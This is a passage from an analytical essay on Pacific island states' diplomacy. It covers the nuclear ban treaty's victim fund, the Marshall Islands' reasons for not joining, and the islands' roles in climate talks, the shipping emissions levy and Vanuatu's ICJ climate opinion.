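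In 2022 the treaty's members agreed to discuss whether such a fund was feasible. Kiribati and Kazakhstan surveyed governments and survivors in April 2024 and circulated draft rules that August, but members disagreed over whether countries outside the treaty should be allowed to contribute and how much say survivors and campaign groups should have. Survivors wanted the fund to accept money from anyone and to give them an advisory panel.

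A fund that relied on treaty members alone would probably be small, because the governments that carried out the tests, and most of their wealthy allies, have not joined. The two co-chairs argued that non-members that donated might later move closer to the treaty, and reported that several were interested. But a government that carried out tests could present a modest donation as the end of its responsibility.

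*Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund* (Atwood and Delaflora Cassol, 2026), a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, compared three options. The UN's disarmament office could run the fund with its existing financial systems, but it would then make the final decisions on projects, and the fund would have to accept money from non-members. Members could keep control by running the fund themselves, but they would have to build an administration. Or they could first collect information on needs and possible donors and decide on the fund later.

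The existing funds that Atwood and Delaflora Cassol studied are also very small. One that supports the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates sales of conventional weapons, gives a project at most $100,000 for one year. A fund of this size could pay to train nurses or equip a clinic, but not to restore an atoll. The Nuclear Claims Tribunal's unpaid property awards in the Marshall Islands equal about 23,000 such grants.

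Governments treated the fund as more certain than it was. After the members' meeting of March 2025, The Astana Times' *UN Nuclear Weapons Ban Conference Chaired by Kazakhstan Concludes with Key Agreements* (2025) cited Kazakhstan's foreign ministry as saying that delegates had approved the proposal and planned to launch the fund at the review conference in late 2026. But the decision aimed to establish it then only "if feasible". On 4 December 2026 the members postponed the fund again, according to *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, an Associated Press story published by WPXI. They agreed instead on a UN-managed programme to match affected communities with governments and organisations that offer help. The programme is close to the first stage of the step-by-step option and guarantees no money.

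Kiribati and Kazakhstan found much broader support for victim assistance outside the treaty. In December 2023, when the treaty had about 70 members, the General Assembly adopted their resolution with 161 votes in favour. Only Britain, France, North Korea and Russia voted against it, and the United States and China were among six abstentions (Maclellan, 2024). The resolution led to a meeting at UN headquarters on 24 April 2026, which the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's *International Meeting on Victim Assistance and Environmental Remediation* describes as the UN's first on the subject.

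Kiribati's role also bears on whether the Marshall Islands gained diplomatic standing by suing the nuclear powers. Kiribati sued no one, but gained influence by joining the treaty and helping to run its work on victims, and it has put its own resolution through the General Assembly. The lawsuits may have helped the Marshall Islands, but a small state with a history of nuclear tests could become influential on the subject without them.

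### Why the Marshall Islands has not joined

The Marshall Islands co-sponsored the resolution that opened the negotiations and voted for the treaty in 2017. Its cabinet approved joining that October, according to ICAN's country profile, and the foreign minister, John Silk, sent parliament a resolution a week later. Parliament never adopted it. Since 2018 the country has abstained on the yearly General Assembly resolution that urges states to join.

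Its governments have given two reasons, the first of which is defence. When the treaty opened for signature, the Marshallese said they would consider "any possible implications on our mutual security relationships". The Compact of Free Association leaves defence to the United States, which tests missiles at Kwajalein that are designed to carry nuclear warheads, though they carry none during the tests. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which tracks how far each country's conduct fits the treaty, considers hosting the tests incompatible with the ban on assistance.

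In *Submission to the Nitijela's Standing Committee on Foreign Affairs and Trade*, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic tried to reassure Marshallese politicians that the Compact can be read as compatible with the TPNW. The clinic's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons and the Compact* notes that the Marshallese must consult the Americans on foreign policy but do not need their approval. In 2009 the Marshall Islands ratified the global ban on nuclear tests, which the United States has signed but not ratified. Palau has a similar compact and has joined the TPNW. But neither example involved giving up a missile range, and the United States would object far more strongly to losing its range at Kwajalein than to the Marshall Islands signing a treaty.

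The second reason is responsibility for the clean-up. President Hilda Heine told Maclellan in 2024 that joining would make her country responsible for "the nuclear mess, which is not ours to clean". She added, "We're not ready to absolve the United States of its responsibility." She suggested talking to the treaty's members about rewording it.

Article 6 preserves other states' obligations, so it does not absolve the United States. Heine still has grounds for caution, because American officials regard the 1986 settlement as final and could cite a Marshallese promise to clean up the islands against any new claim. The practical burden is another reason. In 2022 the Marshallese government sent observers to the members' first meeting to see whether help for victims would be "at scale". A programme for matching requests with offers is unlikely to satisfy that government.

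Defence is probably the greater obstacle, though it is hard to be sure, because the problem of Kwajalein would remain even if members reworded Article 6 of the TPNW. The Marshall Islands' decision to sign the Treaty of Rarotonga in March 2025 is consistent with both reasons, since that treaty permits missile tests without warheads and imposes no duty to clean up old test sites. Heine explained at the time that her country had stayed out of the TPNW and other nuclear treaties largely because of "unique historical and geopolitical circumstances", according to RNZ's *Marshall Islands signs treaty banning nuclear weapons in the South Pacific*.

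Silk, now ambassador to the UN, addressed the review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 2026. He recalled the petitions of 1954 and 1956 and called for an outcome that recognised a responsibility to address the effects of the tests, but did not mention the TPNW. Marshallese opinion on signing is divided. In February 2024 college students in Majuro debated whether to sign, and the side against signing won, though one of the winners told Maclellan afterwards that in his heart he favoured it.

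### Whether the treaty can work without the nuclear powers

By the end of November 2026, the TPNW had 75 members, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). Together, these states make up just over half the world's states. Pacific members include Fiji, Kiribati, Nauru, New Zealand, Palau, Samoa, Solomon Islands, Tuvalu and Vanuatu. Australia, which relies on American nuclear protection, has not joined.

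Supporters say the treaty clarifies the law. The TPNW forbids any use of nuclear weapons, even in the extreme case of self-defence that the ICJ left open in 1996. According to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, Kiribati argued in 2022 that the treaty fills a "missing legal gap" in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The TPNW does clarify the law, but only for its members, none of which had nuclear weapons to use. The United States, Britain and France declared on the day of adoption that they would never join and would not accept any claim that the treaty contributed to customary law. States that object so early and so consistently to a new custom have a good case that it does not bind them.

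Supporters of the nuclear ban treaty hope to change nuclear-armed states' behaviour mainly through stigma. The United States, Russia and China never joined the bans on landmines and cluster bombs, yet the last American maker of cluster bombs stopped production in 2016. But armies can usually do without those weapons, while nuclear-armed governments regard their arsenals as what ultimately guarantees their survival. Even the older bans have weakened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, and by early 2026 five countries bordering Russia had left the landmine treaty.

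Campaigners also press banks and pension funds to stop investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. ABP, the large Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell such holdings. Divestment may embarrass a manufacturer or raise its borrowing costs slightly. It is unlikely to stop production, because governments pay for the weapons through long contracts, and several European investors have loosened their restrictions on arms makers since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

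Stigmatizing nuclear weapons has had poor results among democratic allies of nuclear powers, where it should work best because voters can question nuclear policy. Germany observed the first two meetings of the treaty's members but stayed away from the third, in 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, declined to sign it two years later and joined NATO in 2024. This record also supports the critics' complaint that public pressure falls on open societies and hardly reaches Russia, China or North Korea.

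The critics' simplest argument is that the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 in January 2025, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures reported in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total had fallen from roughly 15,000 in early 2017, but only because the United States and Russia were still dismantling retired warheads. The last treaty limiting those two countries' strategic arsenals expired in February 2026, leaving the arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972.

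The critics are less convincing when they say that the TPNW has divided the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members and weakened that more important agreement. The members do disagree about the TPNW, but this has not caused their review conferences to fail. The 2026 review ended on 22 May without an agreed text, the third failure in a row. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the latest deadlock to Iran and points out that a single regional issue also blocked the 2015 and 2022 reviews. The 2015 failure came two years before the TPNW existed. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds wider divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

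The drafts of the 2026 text show how little a mention of the TPNW can achieve. Negotiators removed a direct call for the United States and Russia to start talks on a new arms treaty, but the fourth draft still referred to the TPNW, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference*. The nuclear powers could accept a sentence acknowledging the ban more easily than a request to negotiate. InDepthNews reports that the United States said in its closing statement, "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty ...", although Article VI of the treaty requires its members to negotiate disarmament.

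Supporters of the TPNW could hardly have got a stronger result by including the nuclear powers in the negotiations. The forums that include them had produced almost nothing on disarmament for twenty years, so the realistic alternative to the TPNW was probably no treaty. The ban required little of its members, since they had no nuclear weapons to give up, and it created duties towards survivors that no earlier nuclear treaty contained. It would require far more of a country such as the Marshall Islands, whose land the United States uses for its nuclear forces.

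The TPNW's first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026. The nine nuclear-armed states boycotted it, though 46 countries attended as observers. In their declaration, the members called for an immediate end to reliance on nuclear weapons in military doctrine. They also warned that AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems could increase the danger, and asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control.

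Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, told reporters that the conference had already influenced two of the absent powers. Britain had opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before, and France had just widened its law on compensation for test victims, WPXI reported. The timing fits her claim, but veterans and French Polynesians had campaigned for such measures for many years, and Parke offered no evidence that either government acted because of the meeting. If the treaty did help, it helped with compensation for past tests, a much smaller concession for a nuclear power than giving up its weapons.

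## Island states in the climate negotiations

Supporters of the nuclear ban wrote their treaty without the nuclear powers, but a climate treaty without the large emitters would do little for a low-lying island. Island states have therefore had to bargain in a forum where large countries can hold up decisions. They organised early, founding the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) at the Second World Climate Conference in Geneva in late 1990, with Vanuatu's UN ambassador, Robert Van Lierop, as its first chair. The alliance now has 39 members, which together produce less than 1 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions.

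Governments began negotiating a climate convention in February 1991. That June, Vanuatu submitted a paper from the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), *The 1991 Proposal on Elements for a Framework Convention on Climate Change*. Its preamble stated that climate change put at risk "the very existence" of low-lying coastal and small island countries. The alliance also wanted industrial countries to pay for the damage, and six months later it proposed a way to calculate the payments.

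### The insurance pool of 1991

The Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS) proposed an international pool to compensate small islands and low-lying developing countries for losses from rising seas, which *An Insurance mechanism for the consequences of sea level rise* (1991) sets out in full. Toussaint (2023), in *Loss and Damage, Climate Victims, and International Climate Law*, credits most of the drafting to Michael Wilford, a maritime and insurance lawyer who worked with a public-interest group that advised the islands without charge. Wilford took the formula for contributions from a 1963 convention on nuclear accidents.

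Industrial countries would first agree on a percentage of their combined gross national product (GNP) to pay in. Each country's share of that sum would then be:

½ × (its GNP ÷ the group's GNP) + ½ × (its CO₂ emissions ÷ the group's CO₂ emissions)

Suppose the group had a GNP of $20 trillion and agreed to pay 0.1 per cent of it, or $20 billion. A country with 30 per cent of the income and 40 per cent of the emissions would owe 35 per cent of the total, which is $7 billion. If it halved its emissions while the others did nothing, its share of emissions would fall to 25 per cent and its bill to $5.5 billion.

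AOSIS presented this as an incentive to pollute less. But the first total depended only on income, so if every country had cut its emissions by the same proportion, no country's bill would have changed. In later periods the parties would have set the total to match the claims they expected, so slower sea-level rise would have saved them all money.

Nobody would have paid anything for at least ten years after the convention took effect. Even then, contributions would fall due only if the world's seas had been rising at an agreed rate. If they had not, the parties would check again every five years. An island could claim once three conditions held:

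- global sea level had risen by an agreed amount and was rising at an agreed rate
- the sea around the insured area had passed an agreed mark above its starting level
- a further year had gone by.

Each island government would list and value its property in advance. For things with a market price, the valuers would start from the area's economic output. According to the notes to the proposal, this was not enough, because people who lost a small island with little economy of its own would still lose their homeland, and perhaps the fishing rights in the surrounding sea. The pool would cover land that people had to abandon, while a separate climate fund would pay for sea walls. If valid claims came to $5 billion and the pool held only $4 billion, the administrators would divide the money equitably, which might mean 80 cents on the dollar for everyone. They could also reduce a claim if the government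 could reasonably have prevented the loss, taking into account whether it could have afforded to.

AOSIS left every threshold and the percentage of income blank, so we can't tell whether the pool would have paid anyone by now. AOSIS warned in its notes that claims might be decades away. In the meantime, at 5 per cent real interest, $1 billion paid in 2002 would grow to $4.3 billion after 30 years.

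The formula set how much each country owed for a risk that many had helped create, without requiring any of them to admit fault. Wilford thought ordinary legal liability would not work, because nobody could trace a particular loss to a particular country's emissions, and the United States firmly opposed liability in any case. The formula also counted only the previous year's emissions, although industrial countries had been burning coal for two centuries. Toussaint thinks this moderation had a drawback, because a pool spreads responsibility so widely that no contributor has to acknowledge any.

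Industrial countries rejected the AOSIS insurance plan. According to the United Nations University's *The insurance scheme proposed by AOSIS*, the plan stayed in the draft convention until the last negotiating session in May 1992. The final text mentions insurance only as one measure that governments should consider for vulnerable countries. Several island states declared when they signed that they were not giving up any rights under international law.

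### From the draft protocol to Copenhagen

The 1992 climate convention set no binding limits on emissions. In September 1994 Trinidad and Tobago, on behalf of the Alliance of Small Island States (AOSIS), submitted the first draft of a protocol requiring industrial countries to cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2005. At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the convention's members declined to adopt the draft but agreed to negotiate binding targets for the same countries. The resulting Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required an average cut of about 5 per cent by 2008–2012. The islands had won a binding treaty, but with roughly a quarter of the reduction they had proposed and a later deadline, and the United States never joined it.

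The alliance later sought a limit on warming itself. The European Union had favoured a limit of 2 degrees Celsius above pre-industrial temperatures since 1996, and by 2009 most large countries accepted that figure. AOSIS wanted 1.5 degrees or lower. The half degree makes a great difference to atolls, because their land is made of coral debris and their reefs protect them from waves. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, estimated in 2018 that 70 to 90 per cent of tropical reefs would be lost at 1.5 degrees and nearly all of them at 2.

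At the Copenhagen conference in December 2009, Tuvalu asked for formal talks on a new binding protocol, and the session stopped when China, India and others objected. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa then settled the main points of an accord among themselves. It mentioned limiting warming to 2 degrees and included a review by 2015 that would consider 1.5. Tuvalu's negotiator, Ian Fry, compared the money on offer to thirty pieces of silver. Tuvalu and a handful of other governments kept the conference from adopting the accord, but President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives urged delegates to accept it. The island states thus disagreed about whether a weak deal was better than none.

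The promised review proved useful to the islands, though it had looked like a minor concession. Between 2013 and 2015, scientists and negotiators examined the evidence together in a series of official meetings. Their report concluded that 2 degrees was not a safe level of warming and that governments should treat it as an upper limit. The islands could now cite a finding from the UN process itself.

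### How 1.5 degrees entered the Paris Agreement

In the months before the December 2015 Paris conference, Tony de Brum, the Marshallese foreign minister who had sued the nuclear powers in 2014, began meeting informally with ministers from rich and poor countries, according to the High Ambition Coalition's tribute to him. Inquirer's *What's behind movement for 'high ambition' in Paris?* reports that he put forward four demands they could all support: strong recognition of the 1.5 degree goal, a clear path to a low-carbon future, new national pledges every five years, and support for developing countries, including $100 billion a year.

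The ministers went public in the second week of the conference, and other governments joined quickly.

| December 2015 | Step |
|---|---|
| 7th | Todd Stern, the chief American negotiator, refers publicly to a "high-ambition coalition" |
| 8th | The EU announces an alliance with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries |
| 9th | The United States joins |
| By the 11th | Canada and then Brazil join |
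| 12th | The Philippines confirms that it has joined, and the conference adopts the agreement |

The High Ambition Coalition claimed more than 100 countries by the time Brazil joined, according to *Brazil becomes latest member of the High Ambition Coalition* (Rattani, 2015). China and India stayed out. Some of the countries were only loosely members, since the group had no agreed draft and its members still differed over how firm the 1.5 degree goal should be.

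The large members had their own reasons for joining. The EU and the United States wanted every country, including China and India, to update its pledge regularly and report its emissions under common rules. That demand was harder to dismiss as Western pressure when a Marshallese minister made it. Brazil's decision to join also separated it from the other large developing countries it usually negotiated with. Supporting the 1.5 degree goal in return required little of the United States, because the goal applied to the world as a whole and each government would write its own pledge.

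The final text commits countries to holding warming "well below" 2 degrees and "pursuing efforts" to limit it to 1.5. The Narwhal reported that both phrases were already in the draft when Canada joined the coalition, so the countries that joined late did not introduce them. The coalition nevertheless credits itself with securing the agreement's most ambitious provisions. Tubiana (2017), France's climate ambassador at the talks, writes more cautiously that it helped finalise the deal and broke a political deadlock. Both Tubiana and the coalition had an interest in a flattering account. The coalition probably mattered most in the last few days, when oil exporters might have had the 1.5 degree phrase deleted if the islands alone had been defending it.

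### The exclusion of liability

The islands also wanted the agreement to deal separately with "loss and damage", meaning harm that people can no longer prevent or adapt to. They got this in Article 8. In exchange they accepted paragraph 51 of the accompanying decision, under which Article 8 "does not involve or provide a basis for any liability or compensation". The US secretary of state, John Kerry, had insisted on this, and said during the talks that Congress would never accept an agreement that created a legal remedy.

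The clause governs only how one article is read and does not affect the rest of international law, which is why Vanuatu could later campaign to put the legal duties of large emitters before the ICJ. Several Pacific governments also declared when they joined the agreement that they had not given up any claims under other rules.

Paragraph 51 has had a much wider political effect. When governments finally agreed in 2022 to discuss paying for loss and damage, they did so on the stated understanding that the talks would not involve liability or compensation, although nothing in the paragraph required this. Toussaint argues that the islands' original complaint gradually turned into an appeal to the goodwill of rich countries. Some island advocates now prefer to make that appeal. Avinash Persaud, then Barbados's climate finance envoy, distinguished reparations for past deeds from a fund that pays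 for recovery, which finance ministers are more likely to support.

### The loss and damage fund

In 2022, 31 years after Vanuatu's proposal, a UN climate conference in Egypt agreed to create a fund for loss and damage. Until then developing countries had secured only research and technical advisory bodies. At the 2021 conference in Glasgow, 134 of them had asked for a way to finance loss and damage, but rich countries had refused. In Egypt the developing countries stayed united, and in the final days the EU accepted the fund on condition that the money went to particularly vulnerable countries. The EU also wanted more countries to contribute. Gaston Browne, the prime minister of Antigua and Barbuda, had said that China and India should pay as well. Neither would have had to pay under the 1991 formula, but China is now the world's largest emitter.

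Contributions to the UN's Loss and Damage Fund are voluntary. By March 2026, 27 countries had pledged $822 million, led by the United Arab Emirates with $100 million and Germany with $98 million, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. The newspaper also puts contributions at $630 million, but that may include signed commitments as well as cash. In Dawn's *Frontline communities face longer wait for funds* (2026), Brandon Wu of the charity ActionAid put the money received at less than $500 million.

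The first call for proposals brought 176 requests from 119 countries. The fund's board had planned to consider four of them, from Jamaica, Haiti, Nigeria and Ivory Coast, in July 2026, but postponed its decisions until December to compare more applications. According to FRLD (2026), the fund's own account, the board raised the budget for this first phase from $250 million to $342 million and reserved at least half of it for small islands and the least developed countries. At $15 million a project, the larger budget would pay for about 22.

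| | US dollars |
|---|---|
| Estimated need, all developing countries | about 400 billion a year |
| First round of requests | 2.8 billion |
| Pledged | 822 million |
| Received by July 2026, on ActionAid's figure | under 500 million |
| Available for the first phase | 342 million |
| Set aside for Nepal, October 2026 | 20 million |
| Paid out by mid-November 2026 | nothing |

The estimate of need comes from the Loss and Damage Collaboration, a campaigning network, as cited in Ekonomim's *İklim Kayıp ve Zarar Fonu'ndan 250 milyon dolarlık ilk destek*. Such estimates depend heavily on which disasters one attributes to climate change and how one values a life or a village. All the pledges so far would cover about 18 hours of the estimated need, or about a week if the true need were a tenth as large.

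The fund first set money aside for a mountain country, Nepal, where floods in August 2026 killed more than 1,000 people. In October the board held its first emergency meeting and reserved $20 million, the most a country can request for one project. Khaleej Times' *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) puts that at less than half of one per cent of the government's estimate for reconstruction. Nepal still had to submit a full proposal. The EU's representative said the decision set no precedent, and Pakistan's told him not to set limits on what the fund could learn from it. "We are not an emergency response fund," one of the fund's co-chairs said in Agence France-Presse's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026).

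Developing countries hold most of the seats on the board, which gives them far more say than they would have under the World Bank's weighted voting, but they cannot use those seats to make anyone contribute. Under the 1991 plan, each government would have received a bill, and governments would have argued about the percentage. Rich countries' pledges so far amount to roughly 0.001 per cent of their annual income.

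### A charge on shipping emissions

Island governments have also looked for money that does not depend on pledges. In March 2021 the Marshall Islands and Solomon Islands proposed that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, charge ships $100 for every tonne of greenhouse gas they emit. Shipping produces nearly 3 per cent of the world's emissions. Revenue from the charge would help vulnerable countries and pay for research into cleaner fuels.

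The Marshall Islands is unusually strong at the IMO because it has one of the world's three largest ship registries, through which foreign owners pay to sail under its flag. A private company in Virginia runs the registry, and for years its staff largely spoke for the country at the agency. In 2015 de Brum went to London himself to call for an emissions target. His government was asking for a charge on its own customers, so it was hard to accuse of seeking limits only for others.

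The International Maritime Organization can decide by majority vote, so no single oil exporter has a veto. In April 2025 its members approved the Net-Zero Framework by 63 votes to 16. The plan was weaker than the levy on every tonne of emissions that some Pacific islands had campaigned for. A ship would pay only if its fuel was dirtier than one of two limits allowed, with a higher price for missing the laxer one. A ship that emits 10,000 tonnes a year would pay $1 million under a levy of $100 a tonne. Under the framework, if it met the laxer limit but missed the stricter one by 10 per cent, it would pay $100 a tonne on about 1,000 tonnes, or $100,000. The islands that had campaigned for the levy abstained because they thought the plan too weak.

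The framework still needed formal adoption, which required two-thirds of the votes. Before the meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened the framework's supporters with sanctions and visa restrictions. Saudi Arabia then moved to postpone the decision for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 votes to 49. The threats probably changed the outcome, since several governments that had supported the framework in April did not oppose the delay.

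Members postponed the decision again in December 2026. By then the islands supported the framework as the best they could get, but the meeting took up a compromise text that weakens it further. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. At first, a single limit on fuel emissions would replace the two limits, and members would negotiate the split and the new targets later. Companies that missed the limit could also invest in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a fund, and might earn a return. One delegate expected this money to go to profitable projects and small islands to benefit last.

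WSOC-TV's *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* reports that talks resume in April 2027 and that ships would not have to comply with any rules before 2030. Simon Kofe, a Tuvaluan minister, said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice instead. In cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*, an observer from a German conservation group counted Panama and Liberia among the framework's opponents. Both have very large ship registries, as the Marshall Islands does, so business interests alone do not explain the Marshallese position.

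### How researchers have measured the alliance's influence

Most studies of AOSIS compare what it asked for with what the final texts contain, and look for evidence that the alliance caused the match. Carola Betzold did this for 1990 to 1997 in *'Borrowing' Power to Influence International Negotiations* (2010). She found that the islands made up for their weakness by borrowing power from outside sources, such as scientific findings, the lawyers who worked for them and sympathetic larger states. They had the most influence while governments were settling general principles, and less once the talks turned to who would cut emissions by how much. The fate of the draft protocol fits this finding well.

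In *Small island developing states and international climate change negotiations* (2014), Inés de Águeda Corneloup and Arthur Mol concluded that the islands had more influence on the talks around the Copenhagen conference than their resources would predict, and that they owed it largely to moral leadership. The islands presented warming as a threat to their survival that others had caused, and they used the press and allied campaigners to keep that argument in front of larger governments. Copenhagen is a demanding test of moral leadership because the conference went badly for almost everyone. It also shows the limits of such leadership, since the islands' main success there was the sentence about reviewing a 1.5-degree limit, whose value became clear only years later.

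The alliance has also found it harder to agree on common positions. Betzold, Castro and Weiler's *AOSIS in the UNFCCC negotiations* (2012) found more divisions among its members' positions as the agenda grew. For example, an atoll state and a forested country such as Papua New Guinea want different things from rules on forests.

An agreement may include something island states demanded without their having caused it. The EU wanted five-yearly pledges for its own reasons and might have got them without the islands. The 1.5 degree goal is better evidence of influence because no large emitter had its own reason to ask for it. These studies also measure influence over wording, where a small delegation can do most, and they provide little evidence of whether countries cut their emissions.

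### The goal and the warming since Paris

The UN Environment Programme now considers it impossible to limit warming to 1.5 degrees with only a slight overshoot. Its 2026 report, summarised in Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), estimates that the world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025. This was 0.1 billion tonnes less than in 2024, too small a drop to show that emissions have peaked. Current policies would lead to 2.8 degrees of warming by 2100. If governments kept their national pledges and continued with similar efforts, warming would reach 2.6 degrees.

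Even in the report's best case, warming peaks at 1.7 or 1.8 degrees around mid-century, with about an even chance of returning to 1.5 by 2100. Emissions would have to fall by 18 per cent between 2025 and 2030, but governments have pledged cuts of 5 to 8 per cent. The world would also have to remove about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, which may not be feasible.

These figures support a harsh view of the Paris bargain, in which the large emitters agreed to a temperature goal but made no concession that would have burdened them. They set their own pledges, owe no compensation under the agreement and face no penalty for missing the goal. The United States has since left the agreement. On this view, the islands used up their moral standing on a symbolic goal and helped the countries that endangered them look generous.

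Defenders of the 1.5 degree limit argue that it had practical effects. The Paris conference asked the IPCC to study warming of 1.5 degrees, and the resulting 2018 report found that meeting the limit would require global net-zero carbon dioxide emissions around 2050. Dozens of governments then adopted that date or one near it, which they would have had less reason to do under a 2 degree limit. The UN Environment Programme now expects 2.8 degrees of warming under current policies, down from the 3 to 3.5 degrees it expected in 2015 under the policies of that time. Judges and campaigners can also compare a government's plans with the limit.

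Most of the improvement since 2015 probably comes from cheap solar panels, wind turbines and batteries, which countries would have bought even without a 1.5 degree goal. But the critics overstate what the islands gave up. The large emitters had refused compensation since 1991 and, since 1995, binding cuts on the scale AOSIS wanted. There is little sign that they would have offered either in Paris if the islands had dropped the temperature goal. The islands' real concession was accepting the exclusion of liability, which has shaped the fund's politics more than it has limited their legal rights.

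The islands were less willing to accept words alone at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya, Turkey. The proposed text acknowledged that the world would overshoot 1.5 degrees but did not mention fossil fuels, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Global Voices' *COP 31 was a flop* (2026) reports that nearly 40 countries objected, including the Marshall Islands, Vanuatu, the EU and Britain. The conference ended without an overall agreement. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU and notes that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weakness on finance. Chatterjee and Kung write for an advocacy group that has long criticised rich countries' conduct in the talks, but the split they describe was real,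 and it set some of the islands against much of the developing world.

Some island states are also working outside the consensus process. Vanuatu and Tuvalu have called since 2022 for a separate treaty to phase out fossil fuels, and in Antalya St Vincent and the Grenadines joined the group behind the proposal. Like the nuclear ban, such a treaty could be concluded without the countries whose participation matters most.

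## Vanuatu and the ICJ opinion on climate change

The island states accepted in Paris that Article 8 would give them no basis for claiming compensation, but they kept whatever rights they had under the rest of international law. Vanuatu led a campaign to have the ICJ explain what those rights were. On 23 July 2025 all fifteen judges agreed that states have legal duties to protect the climate, and that a state that breaches them may owe reparation to those it has harmed.

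### Why Palau's attempt failed

Palau had tried first. In September 2011 its president, Johnson Toribiong, told the General Assembly that Palau and the Marshall Islands would seek an advisory opinion on whether states must ensure that greenhouse gas emissions from their territory do not damage other countries. Palau never brought a resolution to a vote.

The United States opposed the idea, and Palau was in a poor position to resist. Like the Marshall Islands, it relies on the United States for its defence under a compact, and it was waiting for Congress to approve new funding. Toribiong lost the 2012 election, and his successor did not press the proposal. Many governments also feared that a court case would disturb the talks on a new climate treaty, which they planned to finish by 2015. Palau's question probably added to the opposition because it concerned harm that one country's emissions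 do to another, and a large emitter could easily read it as preparation for a legal claim.

By 2019 governments had concluded the Paris Agreement, and the fear of disturbing the talks was much weaker. Vanuatu was also freer to act than Palau. Vanuatu takes aid from Australia and China, among others, but no large emitter is responsible for its defence.

### From a law class to the General Assembly

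The campaign began with 27 law students at the University of the South Pacific's campus in Port Vila, Vanuatu's capital. They wanted to find a legal way to get more done about climate change, and they settled on seeking an advisory opinion from the ICJ. They formed a group, Pacific Islands Students Fighting Climate Change, and wrote to the region's governments. Vanuatu's foreign minister, Ralph Regenvanu, took up the idea, but his country did not formally commit to it for two years.

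| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2019 | The students choose an advisory opinion as their goal |
| August 2019 | Pacific leaders discuss the proposal but only take note of it |
| September 2021 | Vanuatu announces that it will seek the opinion |
| July 2022 | The Pacific Islands Forum backs the request |
| November 2022 | Vanuatu and its partners circulate a first draft to all UN members |
| 29 March 2023 | The General Assembly adopts resolution 77/276 by consensus, with 132 co-sponsors |
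| December 2024 | The judges hold two weeks of hearings |
| 23 July 2025 | The judges deliver their opinion |

Vanuatu secured support from its own region before approaching other states. It then formed a core group of 18 states from several continents, including Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Germany, Morocco, New Zealand, Sierra Leone, Singapore and Vietnam. Governments that wanted weaker wording therefore had to argue with Germany and Singapore as well as Vanuatu. The core group circulated its draft four months before the General Assembly adopted the resolution, which left time to win over doubtful governments.

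Meanwhile, the students helped to start a worldwide youth campaign, and more than a thousand organisations joined an alliance in support. Together they gave the request a public profile that Palau's had lacked. At the start of March 2023, less than four weeks before the Assembly met, two severe cyclones struck Vanuatu within three days.

Vanuatu also had much outside help. Blue Ocean Law, a firm in Guam led by Julian Aguon, ran its legal team. Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, an academic lawyer who had taught at the students' university, was one of its leading counsel. Private foundations and campaign groups paid for part of the work, though nobody seems to have published a full account of the cost. The students had chosen the goal and a Pacific government had adopted it before most of this help arrived, whereas in some small countries outside lawyers take over such campaigns.

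Another small state could copy most of these steps. Patience may be the hardest part to copy, since Vanuatu kept to the plan through several changes of government.

### The wording of the question

The International Court of Justice's *Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (2023) sets out the Assembly's two questions to the Court. The first was what obligations states have under international law to protect the climate from greenhouse gases, for the sake of other states and of present and future generations. The second was what the legal consequences are for states that have caused significant harm to the climate system, with respect to vulnerable countries, especially small islands, and to the people affected.

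The drafters named no country, did not ask whether anybody had broken the law, and left out the words "liability" and "compensation". In the preamble they endorsed the Paris Agreement and the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which countries that have polluted more and can afford more should do more. China and India have long insisted on that principle, so they had less reason to object.

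The second question refers to harm to "the climate system", whereas Palau had asked about harm to other states. An emitter can dispute how much it contributed to a particular flood, but it can hardly deny adding greenhouse gases to the atmosphere. The drafters also asked the judges to have "particular regard" to a list of treaties and principles, which left the judges free to consider others. The legal scholar Harrison notes that the drafters deliberately framed the request this way so that the answer could cover every relevant rule. Some governments later argued that the judges should not consider such a wide range of rules.

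Any member of the Assembly can call for a recorded vote, whatever a resolution's wording. But a government that called for one in March 2023 would have gone on record against clarifying the law and then lost, since the 132 co-sponsors made up more than two-thirds of the UN's 193 members. The United States voiced misgivings but let the resolution pass. The mild wording made it possible to collect so many sponsors, and their number probably did more than the wording itself to discourage a vote.

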